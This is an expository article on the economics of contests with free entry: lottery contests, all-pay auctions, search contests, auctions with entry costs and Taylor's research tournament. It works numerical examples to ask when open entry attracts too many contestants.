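# Does free entry bring too many contestants into winner-take-all contests?

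## Contests with one prize and a choice to enter

In a winner-take-all contest, every entrant bears costs and one receives the whole prize. Research prizes and lobbying for a monopoly licence both work this way. Economists have studied how much people spend in such contests since the 1960s, and in the 1990s some began to ask whether open entry attracts too many contestants. Curtis Taylor in 1995, and Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee in 1999, argued that it does. Their argument depends on how people decide whether to enter and what they do after entering.

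In 1829 the directors of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway offered £500 for the best locomotive. Five machines appeared at the trials at Rainhill that October, and Robert Stephenson's *Rocket* won. The owners of the other four also had costs but received none of the prize money.

The railway was the sponsor of this contest. It set the rules, paid the prize and stood to gain from the entries. A builder's effort was the work and money that went into improving an engine. Before making that effort, a builder faced a fixed entry cost, the least it took to appear at Rainhill. *Contests with Endogenous and Stochastic Entry* (Fu, Jiao and Lu, 2011) compares such a cost to an air ticket that gets Venus Williams to the Australian Open but doesn't help her win. The entry cost also includes income forgone elsewhere. An entry fee, by contrast, is a payment from the entrant to the sponsor or into the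 prize. Under free entry the sponsor charges no fee and turns nobody away, so people keep entering until the expected gain from entering is zero.

W is the prize, n is the number of entrants and f is the fixed entry cost. An entrant's rent is the expected prize minus the expected costs. Rent dissipation is the share of the prize that the contestants together spend trying to win it. (The phrase comes from writers on lobbying, who call the prize itself "the rent".) Economists predict behaviour by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which Corchón's *The theory of contests* describes as a set of choices from which nobody has a reason to depart alone. They usually also assume that entrants are risk-neutral, so that a one-in-five chance of 125 is worth exactly 25 to an entrant.

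### The lottery contest

Gordon Tullock proposed the simplest model in a 1980 essay, "Efficient rent seeking". Each entrant's chance of winning equals that entrant's share of total effort, as if each unit of effort were a raffle ticket. The best entry can therefore lose, although more effort always improves an entrant's chance of winning.

Let a unit of effort cost 1. Someone who puts in effort x, against rivals whose efforts add up to S, expects

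W · x/(x + S) − x − f.

A little more effort raises the chance of winning at the rate S/(x + S)². It is worth making for as long as W times that rate exceeds 1, the cost of the extra unit, so the entrant stops where

W · S/(x + S)² = 1.

The fixed cost f has dropped out, because the entrant has already paid it. If all n entrants are alike they choose the same x, so S = (n − 1)x and x + S = nx. Putting these in gives

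x = W(n − 1)/n².

Each entrant wins with chance 1/n. The rent is therefore W/n − W(n − 1)/n² − f, which comes to

W/n² − f.

The expected net gain from entering falls as the number of contestants, n, grows. People keep entering until it reaches zero, at n = √(W/f), where W is the prize and f is the cost of entry. Corchón derives the same formula by letting people choose between the contest and ordinary productive work, with the return to that work replacing f. A bigger prize attracts more contestants, and better opportunities elsewhere reduce their number.

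Take W = 125 and f = 5.

| Entrants | Effort by each | Total effort | Total entry costs | Total spending | Rent of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.8 | 83.3 | 15 | 98.3 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 20 | 113.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 0 |
| 6 | 17.4 | 104.2 | 30 | 134.2 | −1.5 |
| 8 | 13.7 | 109.4 | 40 | 149.4 | −3.0 |

Five people enter. Each spends 20 on effort and 5 on entry for a one-in-five chance of 125, and between them they spend the whole prize. A sixth would lose by joining. (Fullerton and McAfee's case for admitting only two contestants turns on what those entry costs buy the sponsor.)

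The result does not depend on the fixed cost being small. If f is 31 instead of 5, only two people enter, and each spends 31.25 on effort. Their effort uses up half the prize of 125, and their entry costs add another 62, which brings the total to 124.5. Counting effort alone would therefore miss almost half of what they spent. Cornes and Hartley (2002) make this point in general in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*. Four entrants in a lottery contest spend 75% of the prize on effort. If free entry stopped at four, a fifth must have expected to lose, so f must be at least 4% of the prize. With entry costs included, the four have spent at least 91%. Some of the prize can be left unspent because the number of entrants must be a whole number.

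How spending divides between effort and entry depends on how quickly the returns to effort diminish. In the raffle above, a tiny fixed cost draws many entrants, but their combined entry costs are small. With f = 0.05, fifty entrants spend 122.5 on effort and 2.5 on entry. Cornes and Hartley also let the chance of winning depend on effort raised to a power r below 1, so that doubling your effort less than doubles your weight in the draw. With r at one half, spending on effort comes to only about half the prize however many people compete, and as f shrinks, total entry costs approach the other half.

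### How entry came into the theory

Tullock in 1967, and Anne Krueger and Richard Posner in the 1970s, assumed that people would spend a dollar to capture a dollar, as competitive firms do. But in his 1980 essay, Tullock found that with a fixed number of contestants, total spending was well below the prize, and in some numerical cases above it. The cases above it cannot be equilibria, since anyone can choose not to enter and lose nothing.

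William Corcoran replied in 1984 that the number of contestants should not be fixed, because people would enter until the expected profit was zero, and spending would then equal the prize after all. His model had no fixed entry cost. Without f, the rent in the ordinary lottery contest is W/n², which is positive for every n, so entry never stops. Entry stops only when r is above 1, which means that effort has increasing returns. Setting the rent to zero then gives n = r/(r − 1), or five entrants when r is 1.25. Corcoran and Karels (1985), in *Efficient rents 1 rent-seeking behavior in the long-run*, treated the cases on either side of r = 1 separately. In the same issue of *Public Choice*, Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985), in *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking*, pointed out that Corcoran's zero-profit result makes sense only for r between 1 and 2. They also objected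 to letting the sponsor fix the number of places, because people would then spend money to influence it. Their own model had a fixed entry cost, as has most later work on entry.

### The all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder is certain to win, and everyone gives up what they bid, whether effort or money. It suits cases where the sponsor can measure quality exactly, or where an official sells a licence to whoever offers the largest bribe.

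No fixed set of bids is stable in this contest. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, go through the possibilities. Anyone who bids a positive amount below the top bid loses that money and would do better to bid nothing. A lone top bidder could bid slightly less and still win. If several contestants tie at the top, any of them gains by bidding slightly more, and if all bid zero, any of them could win the prize by bidding a penny.

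So contestants have to bid unpredictably. In Hillman and Samet's equilibrium, each draws a bid at random between 0 and W, and the chance that the bid is no higher than x is (x/W)^(1/(n − 1)). The chance that a bid of x beats all n − 1 rivals is this expression raised to the power n − 1, which is x/W. A bid of x therefore wins x on average and costs x. Since every bid breaks even on average, each entrant is willing to choose one at random.

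The average bid is W/n, so the bids add up to W on average, however many contestants there are. With W = 125, two contestants are equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 125, and they average 62.5 each. Five contestants average 25 each, but half of all bids are below 8 and an occasional one is near 125. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, later found a continuum of further equilibria for three or more equal contestants, in which some of them bid zero part of the time. In all of these, contestants still expect to gain nothing, and expected bids still sum to the prize.

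This leaves nothing to cover the cost of entry. If two people each spend 5 to enter and then learn that the other has entered, each can expect to lose 5. If people decided one at a time and could see earlier decisions, only the first would enter, and that person would collect 125 after spending 5. The prospect of fierce competition after entry can therefore keep competitors away, leaving a sponsor who hoped for that competition with one entrant who makes no effort.

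### The search contest

Research is often more like repeated trying than bidding. In a search contest, each entrant pays c for a draw, sees how good the result is, and either stops or pays for another, up to T draws. The best result submitted wins. Taylor's research tournament is a search contest. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) work out the general case in *Search Contests*, starting with searchers who may draw as often as they like.

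Each searcher adopts an acceptance threshold, a quality at which to stop and submit. Suppose all n use the same one. A result exactly at the threshold would lose to every rival, since theirs all lie above it, so a searcher standing there has nothing worth protecting. The next draw must then just pay for itself. If q is the chance that a draw clears the threshold, and a draw that clears it wins one time in n, then

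q · W/n = c, or q = nc/W.

With a prize of W = 125, five searchers and a cost of c = 1 per draw, each searcher accepts only the best 4% of results, so each makes 25 draws and spends 25 on average. Their total expected spending is 125, which again equals the prize. The distribution of quality doesn't affect these numbers, but it matters a good deal to the sponsor because it affects how good the winning design is.

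Unlimited search, like the all-pay auction, leaves no rent out of which to pay a fixed entry cost. A limit on draws changes this. A searcher may then use up all T of them without reaching the threshold, and if every rival does the same, a mediocre result can win. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that a searcher's whole rent comes from these soft victories, in which no rival has cleared the threshold. Let A be the chance that a given searcher never clears it. The searchers then spend a share of the prize equal to

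1 − nA^(n − 1) + (n − 1)A^n.

With five searchers and A at one half, this is about 81%. Each searcher keeps 4.7 of the 125, which covers a fixed entry cost of up to 4.7.

### Entry by chance

The formula n = √(W/f) gives the number of entrants but not which firms they are. Suppose ten firms could enter the lottery contest above, but only five can do so without expecting a loss. Cornes and Hartley have the firms decide in a known order, each seeing what the earlier ones did, so the first five enter. This settles who enters, but firms usually commit money without knowing who else is about to.

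Tullock noticed that if everyone stays out because they expect to lose money, a single entrant could take the prize for almost nothing. So neither everyone staying out nor everyone entering can be the answer. Higgins and colleagues resolved this puzzle by letting each potential entrant enter with some probability p, set so that entering and staying out are equally good on average. The number of entrants is then random, like the number of heads in a run of coin tosses.

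Suppose the ten firms decide in this way and learn how many have entered before they choose their effort. They break even on average when each enters with a probability of about 53%. Exactly five firms enter only about 24% of the time. About 45% of the time six or more enter, and each entrant can then expect a loss. Eight entrants, for example, would spend a total of 149 to win a prize of 125. About 30% of the time four or fewer enter, and they do well. On average, total spending still matches the prize. Higgins and colleagues recall Frank Knight's example of the California gold rush, in which people overinvested because no prospector could tell how many others would stake claims. A crowded contest therefore doesn't show that the rules attract too many entrants on average.

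Random entry can also leave a contest with no entrants. Hillman and Samet add to the all-pay auction a minimum outlay that counts towards the bid. With six potential bidders, W = 125 and a minimum of 5, each stays out a little over half the time, and nobody bids in about one contest in fifty. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2007), in *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking*, call the unclaimed prize a "lost treasure". Society loses nothing from an empty contest if the contestants would only have competed for an existing privilege, but it does lose if they would have discovered something. In the paper's lottery-type model, once people randomise their entry, expected spending plus the expected lost treasure always equals the full prize. With more potential entrants, or more effective ones, expected spending falls and the expected lost treasure rises.

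### What leaves rents in place

These results assume many identical people who are free to enter, but people often differ in ability. Cornes and Hartley consider a lottery contest without entry costs, where one contestant faces an unlimited number of ordinary rivals and spends twice as effectively as any of them. Total spending levels off at 75% of the prize, and the strong contestant gains the other 25% on average. In the all-pay auction, Baye and colleagues find that a single strongest contestant keeps their full advantage over the runner-up. For example, someone who values winning at 150 and faces rivals who value it at 125 expects to gain 25. But Cornes and Hartley show that when many contestants are of the strongest type, they compete this advantage away and, if entry costs are small, weaker contestants stay out.

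A cap on effort also protects rents, as the limit on draws does in the search contest, and so does a shortage of people able to compete. If only three firms can build the machine, each keeps 8.9 in the lottery example because no fourth firm can enter. Hillman and Samet mention connections and inside knowledge as reasons few people may be able to lobby, though in their model two equal rivals are enough to use up the prize. Risk aversion also lowers spending, since a risk-averse entrant will not pay 25 for a one-in-five chance of 125.

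Misjudgement can instead increase entry. In *Overconfidence in Tullock contests*, Sekeris and a co-author (2025) study contestants who overestimate how much their own effort improves their chances of winning. More of them enter as overconfidence rises, and together they can spend more than the prize is worth, which contestants with accurate beliefs do only by bad luck.

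## What counts as too many entrants

In the lottery contest with a prize of 125 and an entry cost of 5, five people enter and together spend as much as the prize is worth. Five is too many only if fewer entrants would better serve the objective used to judge the contest. A railway that wants a good locomotive, a charity selling raffle tickets and a government watching firms lobby for a licence have different objectives, so they would give different answers. Writers on contests have used at least four objectives.

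### Four standards

Total surplus is the value of the best entry minus everything the entrants spend on entry and effort. The prize cancels out because it only moves money from the sponsor to the winner. The £500 prize at Rainhill therefore did not reduce Britain's total surplus, but the work on the four losing engines did.

The sponsor's gain is the value of the best entry minus the sponsor's net payments, that is, the prize less any fees collected. Ozdenoren and Erkurt put both standards into one formula:

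value of best entry − W + α(W − entrants' costs).

The bracket is the entrants' combined rent, and α, between 0 and 1, is its weight. At α = 0 the formula gives the sponsor's gain. At α = 1 the prize cancels, leaving total surplus. If competition uses up all the rent, the bracket is zero and the two standards agree. Ye (2004), in *Optimal Auctions with Endogenous Entry*, applies the same reasoning to auctions. Once entry has driven the bidders' rents to zero, the seller's expected revenue equals the total surplus, so the best auction for the seller must also be efficient.

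A charity running a raffle cares about total effort because every ticket brings in money, whether or not it wins. A manager running a sales contest also cares about total effort. In the lottery contest, total effort rises with every entrant, so by this standard there can never be too many. In the all-pay auction, expected bids sum to the prize once there are two bidders, so adding more doesn't change expected total effort.

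When firms lobby for an existing privilege, such as a licence, the opposite standard applies and only waste counts. One firm will get the licence in any case, and the applicants' spending doesn't make it more valuable. In the lottery contest above, a single entrant would spend only the entry cost of 5, while two would spend 72.5, so more than one applicant is too many.

The choice of standard can change whether a policy looks worthwhile. In *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, Ghosh and McAfee (2012) study online contests in which people decide whether to contribute and how good a contribution to make. They find that using money from a fixed prize budget to pay people to enter may raise the average quality of contributions but doesn't raise the expected quality of the best one.

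Economists often treat full rent dissipation as a sign of excessive entry, and in the lobbying case they are right. But when a contest produces something, the spending may be worth it. If five firms spend a total of 125 on designs and the best design is worth 1,000 to the sponsor, the total surplus is 875. Four or six firms might have produced a larger surplus. That depends on how much the best design improves when another firm joins, which we can't tell from the spending alone.

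### What one more entrant adds

Suppose each entrant pays f, takes a single draw of quality from the same distribution and submits the result. Effort plays no part, so only the number of entrants matters. Let B(n) be the expected value to the sponsor of the best of n draws. The nth entrant changes total surplus by

B(n) − B(n − 1) − f.

Someone deciding whether to enter looks at W/n − f instead. The W/n comes entirely out of the rivals' expected winnings, because the other n − 1 entrants used to share W and now share W(n − 1)/n. The sponsor gains B(n) − B(n − 1). If that gain is smaller than the rivals' loss of W/n, a person can profit from entering while leaving everyone together worse off.

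The size of the improvement follows from a short argument. Take n draws and remove one at random. With probability (n − 1)/n it was not the best, and the best result is unchanged. With probability 1/n it was the best, and the sponsor has to fall back on the second best. What remains is n − 1 ordinary draws, so for two or more entrants

B(n) − B(n − 1) = (1/n) × the expected gap between the best and second best of n.

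Levin and Smith (1994) derive the same identity by calculus in *Equilibrium in Auctions with Entry*. The identity holds for any distribution with a finite average.

Each of the n entrants expects to receive W/n, the prize divided by the number of entrants. The winner improves the sponsor's position only by the gap between the winning entry and the runner-up, which the sponsor would otherwise have used, so each entrant's expected contribution is that gap divided by n. Since both amounts are divided by n, it is enough to compare the prize with the gap. If they are equal, people enter exactly when doing so raises total surplus. A larger fixed prize attracts too many entrants, and a smaller one too few.

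### A worked example

Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and a draw costs 2 with no other entry cost, so f = 2. On average, n draws divide the range into n + 1 equal parts. The best draw therefore averages 100n/(n + 1), the gap between it and the next-best draw averages 100/(n + 1), and the nth entrant raises the average best draw by 100/(n(n + 1)). Free entry brings W/2 entrants.

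| Prize | Entrants | Expected best | Gap to second best | Added by the last entrant | Total costs | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 8 | 72 |
| 12 | 6 | 85.7 | 14.3 | 2.4 | 12 | 73.7 |
| 14 | 7 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 14 | 73.5 |
| 24 | 12 | 92.3 | 7.7 | 0.6 | 24 | 68.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 96.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 50 | 46.2 |

The sixth entrant adds 2.4 at a cost of 2, and the seventh adds only 1.8, so six is the best number. A prize of 8 attracts too few entrants. A prize of 50 attracts so many that the surplus falls below the 48 that one entrant would produce alone. In every row the entrants spend the entire prize, so full dissipation occurs whether there are too few entrants, the right number or too many.

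Because entrants come in whole numbers, any fixed prize from 12 up to just under 14 attracts exactly six. A sponsor free to choose the prize would offer 12, which leaves the entrants no rent. The sponsor then gains the full surplus of 73.7, so maximising its own gain also maximises total surplus, without a fee or a limit on places.

Here, doubling the field from six to twelve loses 5.4 out of 73.7, while adding only one entrant loses 0.2. The number of surplus contestants is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do.

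If the prize is fixed at 50, the standards give different answers. Total surplus is still highest with six entrants. But a sponsor who must pay 50 and cannot charge an entry fee has no reason to turn anyone away, getting 96.2 − 50 = 46.2 from 25 entrants and only 35.7 from six, who would keep 38 in rent between them. With a fee of 6.33 per entrant, the sponsor could collect that 38 and would then want six entrants too.

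The right number also depends on how often exceptional results occur. Suppose quality still averages 50 but follows an exponential distribution, in which most draws are modest and a few are very good. The expected gap is then 50 however many people enter. A prize of 50 again brings 25 entrants, which is now exactly the right number.

### Auctions in which the winner keeps the gap

The sponsor in the example had to pick the correct prize, but in some auctions the winner receives the gap without anyone calculating it. Suppose each bidder spends f to find out what an item is worth to them, and the valuations are independent. In an ascending auction, the bidding stops when the bidder with the second-highest valuation drops out. The winner pays roughly that valuation and keeps the difference between it and their own.

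With valuations spread evenly from 0 to 100 and an entry cost of 2, a sixth bidder expects to gain 14.3/6, or 2.4, and enters. A seventh would expect 1.8 and stays out. The seller receives 71.4 on average and the six bidders together keep 2.3 after their entry costs, which adds up to the same 73.7.

McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Auctions with Entry*, reached this result for sealed-bid auctions, where the winner pays the same amount on average, and applied it to weapons procurement. The US Department of Defense was subsidising a second firm's investment in some weapons systems so that the existing producer would face competition. In their model the subsidy is unnecessary, because a firm whose entry would be worth its cost to the buyer would find it profitable to enter anyway.

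In McAfee and McMillan's model, a definite number of bidders enter. Levin and Smith find that the incentive to enter is still correct when entry is random, so neither a fee nor a minimum price improves the outcome. But because nobody coordinates the decisions, the number of entrants varies, which lowers the average surplus. In the uniform example with a very large pool of potential bidders, about seven enter on average, sometimes far more or fewer, and the surplus averages 71.7 instead of 73.7. Levin and Smith show that the surplus falls as the pool grows, so a seller can gain by restricting who may bid even though no individual bidder has too strong a reason to enter.

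The result depends on the winner keeping exactly the gap in value between the best and second-best bidders. An oil field holds the same amount of oil whoever wins it, so the gap is zero, and a second bidder is useful only in case nobody else turns up. But bidders work from different estimates, and the winner usually keeps some profit. Levin and Smith find that free entry is then excessive and that the seller should charge a fee. They also find that when bidders' personal valuations are correlated, entry is efficient if the winner pays the second-highest bid but excessive if winners pay their own bids. This fits the same pattern, because competition in the second format leaves the winner with more than the gap.

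The level of entry that is best for the seller can also differ from the level that is best for society. Moreno and Wooders (2011), in *Auctions with heterogeneous entry costs*, study bidders who each know only their own entry cost. An admission fee then raises the seller's revenue, whereas with identical costs the seller does best without one. Gentry, Li and Lu (2017), in *Auctions with selective entry*, study auctions in which the bidders who enter may be a selected group, such as those who already suspect that they value the item highly. They find that a revenue-maximising seller will typically set minimum prices above the efficient level. In both settings, some bidders keep a rent that the seller would like to capture, even if doing so reduces total surplus.

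### Prizes set by the market

A patent gives the first inventor the profits of a monopoly. Those profits depend on how much people will pay for the product, not on how far ahead of the next firm the inventor was. For example, Elisha Gray's papers describing a telephone reached the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876 as Alexander Graham Bell's application, and Bell received the patent.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979) models such a race. Each firm makes one payment at the start, which gives it a constant chance per year of completing the invention, and the first to finish gets the patent. If each firm's spending is held fixed and one firm alone would take ten years on average, ten firms would take an average of one year. The tenth firm shortens the expected wait by about 40 days, but it gets a one-in-ten chance of the whole patent.

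In the full model, firms also choose how much to spend. Each spends less when it has more rivals, but the invention still arrives sooner because the combined chance of success rises. Loury finds that, for a given number of firms, each spends too much because it ignores how its progress hurts the others' prospects. Too many firms also join, because they keep entering while any expected profit remains. If returns to spending diminish from the first dollar, expected profit stays positive however many firms enter. If returns increase at first, entry stops at a finite number of firms, each spending less than the amount that buys the most speed per dollar.

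This verdict assumes that the invention is worth no more to society than the patent is to its owner. If users would gain far more than they pay, 40 days may be worth a great deal, and a race that looks overcrowded by Loury's accounting could have too few firms.

Ordinary markets can have the same problem without a formal prize. In *Free entry and social inefficiency*, Mankiw and Whinston (1986) consider firms that pay a set-up cost and then sell identical products. A new firm takes some of its customers from existing firms, which cut their output in response. They call this "business stealing". The entrant gains from those sales, but for society the sales have only moved from one seller to another, and another set-up cost has been paid. If prices exceed the cost of making one more unit, free entry brings more firms than a planner would choose to maximize total surplus. This planner can control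 the number of firms but not how they behave after entering.

In an example with a straight-line demand curve, seven firms enter a smaller market where three would be best, and 26 enter a larger one where eight would be best. The loss is 7.8% of the potential surplus in the smaller market and 3.8% in the larger, so here too the number of extra firms is a poor guide to the damage. If the firms instead act as a cartel, which is the market equivalent of a lobbying contest, total output stays the same however many join. One firm would be enough, but new firms keep entering until set-up costs have absorbed the monopoly profit.

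Entry can be efficient or even too low despite business stealing, because entrants may also create benefits they cannot charge for. Mankiw and Whinston show that when products differ, buyers gain from variety, and this gain can outweigh the stolen business and leave too few firms. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) finds that entry is always too low when competition is "business-enhancing", meaning that a newcomer leads existing firms to produce more. In *Efficient Entry in Competing Auctions* (Albrecht, Gautier and Vroman, 2013), a new seller draws bidders away from other auctions but leaves the winning bidder the gap between the two highest valuations. In a large market, the other sellers' loss equals the winning bidder's gain, so the right number of sellers enter. Entrants in a research contest might also create uncaptured benefits if the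 sponsor learns something useful from the losing designs.

### When the prize must also motivate effort

In the one-draw contest, the prize affects only how many people enter, so the sponsor can set it for that purpose alone. When quality depends on effort, the prize also determines how hard each entrant works. If we ignore the fact that n must be a whole number, free entry in the lottery contest continues until W = fn². Each entrant's effort, W(n − 1)/n², is then f(n − 1), so the sponsor cannot use the prize to change the number of entrants without also changing how hard each one works.

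With f = 5, a prize of 20 attracts two entrants who each put in 5, and a prize of 125 attracts five who each put in 20. Suppose the sponsor believes that the best design would come from two entrants who each put in 50. No single prize can produce that under free entry. Two contestants would each put in 50 for a prize of 200 if no one else could enter, but each would keep a rent of 45. With free entry, that rent would attract others until six had entered, and each would put in only 27.8.

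To get two hard-working entrants, the sponsor needs a second instrument, such as a limit of two places or an entry fee. Any fee from 18 to 45 would keep out a third entrant, who could expect to make only 17.2 before paying it. The same problem arises when a market sets the prize. A government may not easily be able to change what an invention earns, but it can tax or license the firms that pursue it. Whether six entrants are too many depends on the standard, though. A sponsor who valued total effort would let all six in, because they supply 167 units between them, compared with 100 from the two hard-working entrants.

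## Taylor's research tournament

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, argued that a sponsor buying research should charge an entry fee and limit the number of contestants. His research tournament is a search contest with a deadline and a prize that the sponsor announces in advance.

### A prize in place of a contract

Suppose an air force wants a better radar. If it pays a laboratory by the hour, it can count the hours but can't tell how much useful thinking the laboratory did. If it promises to pay more for a better radar, it will have a reason to call a good radar mediocre, and a judge will struggle to say who is right. In Taylor's terms, contracting for research is often infeasible because the inputs are unobservable and a court cannot verify the outcome.

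A prize avoids both problems. A court can easily check whether the sponsor paid somebody the promised sum. Since the sponsor owes that sum whichever entry it picks, it gains nothing by understating the entries' quality, and it will want to pick the best one because it will use the winner. The firms work for the chance of winning, so nobody has to supervise them. Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, thought the US Department of Defense could save a great deal this way. They cited a 1992 estimate by the Carnegie Commission that oversight took about 40% of the department's acquisition budget.

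The "golden carrot" of Taylor's title was a prize for a refrigerator. In the early 1990s, 24 US electric utilities offered $30 million for a model that used at least 25% less electricity and no ozone-depleting chemicals. According to *Super Efficient Refrigerators*, an account of the programme, the winner also had to compete with ordinary models on style, features and price. A court would have had more trouble judging style than measuring electricity use. The contest drew 500 responses, according to the Los Angeles Times report *A Cool $30 Million*. Keller, in a review of innovation tournaments, reports that the organisers limited the final stage to two of the 14 contestants, Whirlpool and Frigidaire. Whirlpool won in June 1993.

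Keller also repeats Taylor's distinction between a tournament and a race. In a patent race like Loury's, the firms know what they must invent but not when one of them will succeed, so a larger prize brings an earlier invention. In a tournament they know the closing date but not how good the winning entry will be, so a larger prize brings a better invention.

### How the tournament runs

The sponsor announces the prize W, the number of firms it will admit, the entry fee and a deadline T periods away. The invited firms, which are identical and risk-neutral, decide whether to pay the fee and enter. In each period, a firm that has entered may spend c to produce one design, whose quality is drawn from a distribution that all the firms know. It keeps its earlier designs, so a bad draw costs it only c. No firm sees its rivals' results. At the deadline each firm submits its best design, and the sponsor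 pays W to the winner.

Taylor looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's plan must be its best choice at every stage of the tournament. The firms therefore reason backwards, working out first how they would search against n − 1 rivals, then what they would earn, and finally whether entering is worth the fee. The fee doesn't affect how hard they search, for the same reason that the fixed cost didn't affect effort in the lottery contest.

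As in the one-draw example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each draw costs 2 and there is no fixed entry cost. Each firm can now make up to five draws, and the sponsor admits two firms and offers a prize of 16.

### Why firms use a single threshold

Another draw helps a firm only if it beats the firm's best result so far. The better that result is, the less likely the draw is to beat it, and the less the firm has to gain, because it will probably win anyway. The firm should therefore keep drawing until its best result reaches the quality at which another draw is worth exactly its cost.

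A firm stays equally choosy as the deadline approaches because it keeps its old results. If a firm exactly at its threshold draws again with several periods left, its best result will still be at or above the threshold, so it will stop after that draw. It therefore faces the same choice as it would with only one draw left. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that this changes when searchers cannot return to earlier options. For example, an employer who loses every candidate she turns down accepts weaker candidates as her deadline approaches.

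In the example, both firms use a threshold of 70. A firm that stops at exactly 70 wins only if its rival misses 70 five times in a row, which happens about 17% of the time. If the firm draws again, it has a 30% chance of a result above 70. Such a result beats a rival that missed 70 and has an even chance against one that cleared it, so the firm's chance of winning rises to about 58%, a gain of about 42 percentage points. The extra draw therefore adds 30% of 42 points, or about 12.5 points, to the firm's chance of winning. With a prize of 16, that increase is worth about 2, which equals the cost of the draw.

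For two firms in general, let a be the chance that a single draw falls below the threshold. All T draws fall below it with probability a^T, and the same reasoning gives

c = W(1 − a)(1 − a^T)/2.

As the threshold rises, a goes from 0 to 1 and the right-hand side falls steadily from W/2 to zero, so for any c below W/2, exactly one threshold satisfies the equation. Taylor proved that his tournament has a unique equilibrium. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove it for the version without an entry fee, for any number of firms as long as the prize exceeds the total cost of one draw each (nc < W), and they rule out equilibria in which identical firms use different thresholds. Uniqueness depends on the deadline, because if three or more searchers may draw without limit, there are also equilibria in which some search less than the others and expect to gain nothing. Uniqueness lets a sponsor predict how much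 search a given prize will produce.

Firms can't easily calculate this threshold, so Fullerton and colleagues tested whether people behave as if they had calculated it. They recruited 103 undergraduates at the University of New Mexico and had them pay for random numbers between 0 and 999, with a prize for the highest number in each group. The subjects knew the cost of a draw, the maximum number of draws and the size of their group. Most seemed to keep drawing until they reached some threshold, but the thresholds varied a good deal from person to person. The averages were close to what the theory predicted except in the treatment that combined a large group with a long time limit.

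In contests with only two periods, groups did less research than predicted because the eager searchers had no time to make up for the cautious ones. In longer contests with several competitors, the eager searchers did make up for the cautious ones, and sometimes the group spent too much. Fullerton and colleagues concluded that a government should pay attention to the length of a tournament and the number of competitors, and leave each firm's effort alone. Their results support the threshold part of Taylor's theory. But the experimenters assigned the groups and gave every subject enough money to draw in every period, so we can learn little from the results about who would have chosen to enter.

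### The case against free entry

Taylor argued that each firm will search less when another rival enters, because a draw costs as much as before but is less likely to lead to the prize. He concluded that the sponsor should limit the number of firms and use an entry fee to collect what those firms expect to gain.

The table keeps the prize at 16 and adds firms. Each firm may still draw up to five times, and the figures are rounded.

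| Firms | Threshold | Average draws per firm | Average best design | Total research cost | Rent of each firm before any fee | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 2.8 | 87.8 | 11.1 | 2.46 | 76.8 |
| 3 | 66 | 2.6 | 90.2 | 15.3 | 0.22 | 74.9 |
| 4 | 52 | 2.0 | 90.0 | 16.0 | under 0.01 | 74.0 |
| 6 | 25 | 1.3 | 89.3 | 16.0 | under 0.01 | 73.3 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.0 | 88.9 | 16.0 | 0 | 72.9 |

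Taylor said that each firm searches less as the field grows, but Ozdenoren and Erkurt showed in 2026 that this does not hold in general. When draws are cheap relative to the prize, an additional rival can raise the quality threshold at which a firm stops searching.

Without a fee, every firm up to the seventh can expect a small profit, and entry stops at eight. With eight firms, each draws once and submits whatever it gets, as in the one-draw contest. They make eight draws in total, compared with about five and a half when there are two firms, but their best result is only one point better on average. Two firms use their draws more carefully because each can try again after a bad result and stop after a good one, whereas all eight firms pay for a draw however well the others have done.

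The sponsor could try to fix this by changing the prize. With free entry, its best choice is a prize just under 12, which attracts five firms and yields a surplus of about 74.1. That is still 2.7 less than the surplus from two firms competing for a prize of 16.

A larger field can still be worthwhile even if each firm searches less. With three firms instead of two, each searches a little less, but the best design is better on average, at 90.2 rather than 87.8. The third firm isn't worth adding here because it raises total research costs by 4.3 and improves the best design by only 2.4. If exceptional designs were more common, the gain could exceed the cost.

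### What the entry fee does

With two firms and a prize of 16, each firm wins half the time and expects to receive 8. Each spends about 5.5 on research, leaving an expected profit of 2.46. The sponsor can therefore charge each firm an entry fee of up to 2.46 without driving it away. At that fee, the sponsor pays out 16 and takes back about 4.9, for a net payment of 11.1, which equals the two firms' total research spending.

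This works for any number of firms. Let B be the expected value of the best design and K the average research cost of each firm. A firm that also pays a fixed entry cost f has a rent of W/n − K − f. If the fee equals that rent, the sponsor's gain is

B − W + n(W/n − K − f) = B − nK − nf.

The right-hand side is total surplus. The prize cancels out, as it does when free entry uses up all the rent, but here without the extra entrants. Because the sponsor now bears every research cost through its net payment, it wants the amount of research that maximises total surplus.

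Without the fee, the sponsor must use the prize alone to control both how hard the firms search and how much money they keep. If it can limit the field to two firms but cannot charge them, its best prize is about 9.6. The firms then lower their threshold to 56, and total surplus falls from 76.8 to 75.9. The firms keep about 1 of that between them, which leaves the sponsor with 74.8. The sponsor knowingly buys too little research because the firms would keep part of every additional pound of prize money as rent.

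As in the lottery contest, the fee can also keep out a third firm, which would expect to make only 0.22 before paying it. Invitations are still useful because they stop the number of entrants from varying by chance, as it does when many identical firms decide at once whether to enter.

### Overshooting and falling short

A sponsor who could see every result, direct every laboratory and take as long as it liked would stop the search at the first result of 80 or more. From 80, another draw has a 20% chance of doing better, by 10 on average, so its expected gain of 2 only equals its cost. The search would take five draws on average and end with a design averaging 90, for a net gain of 80. Economists call this ideal the first best.

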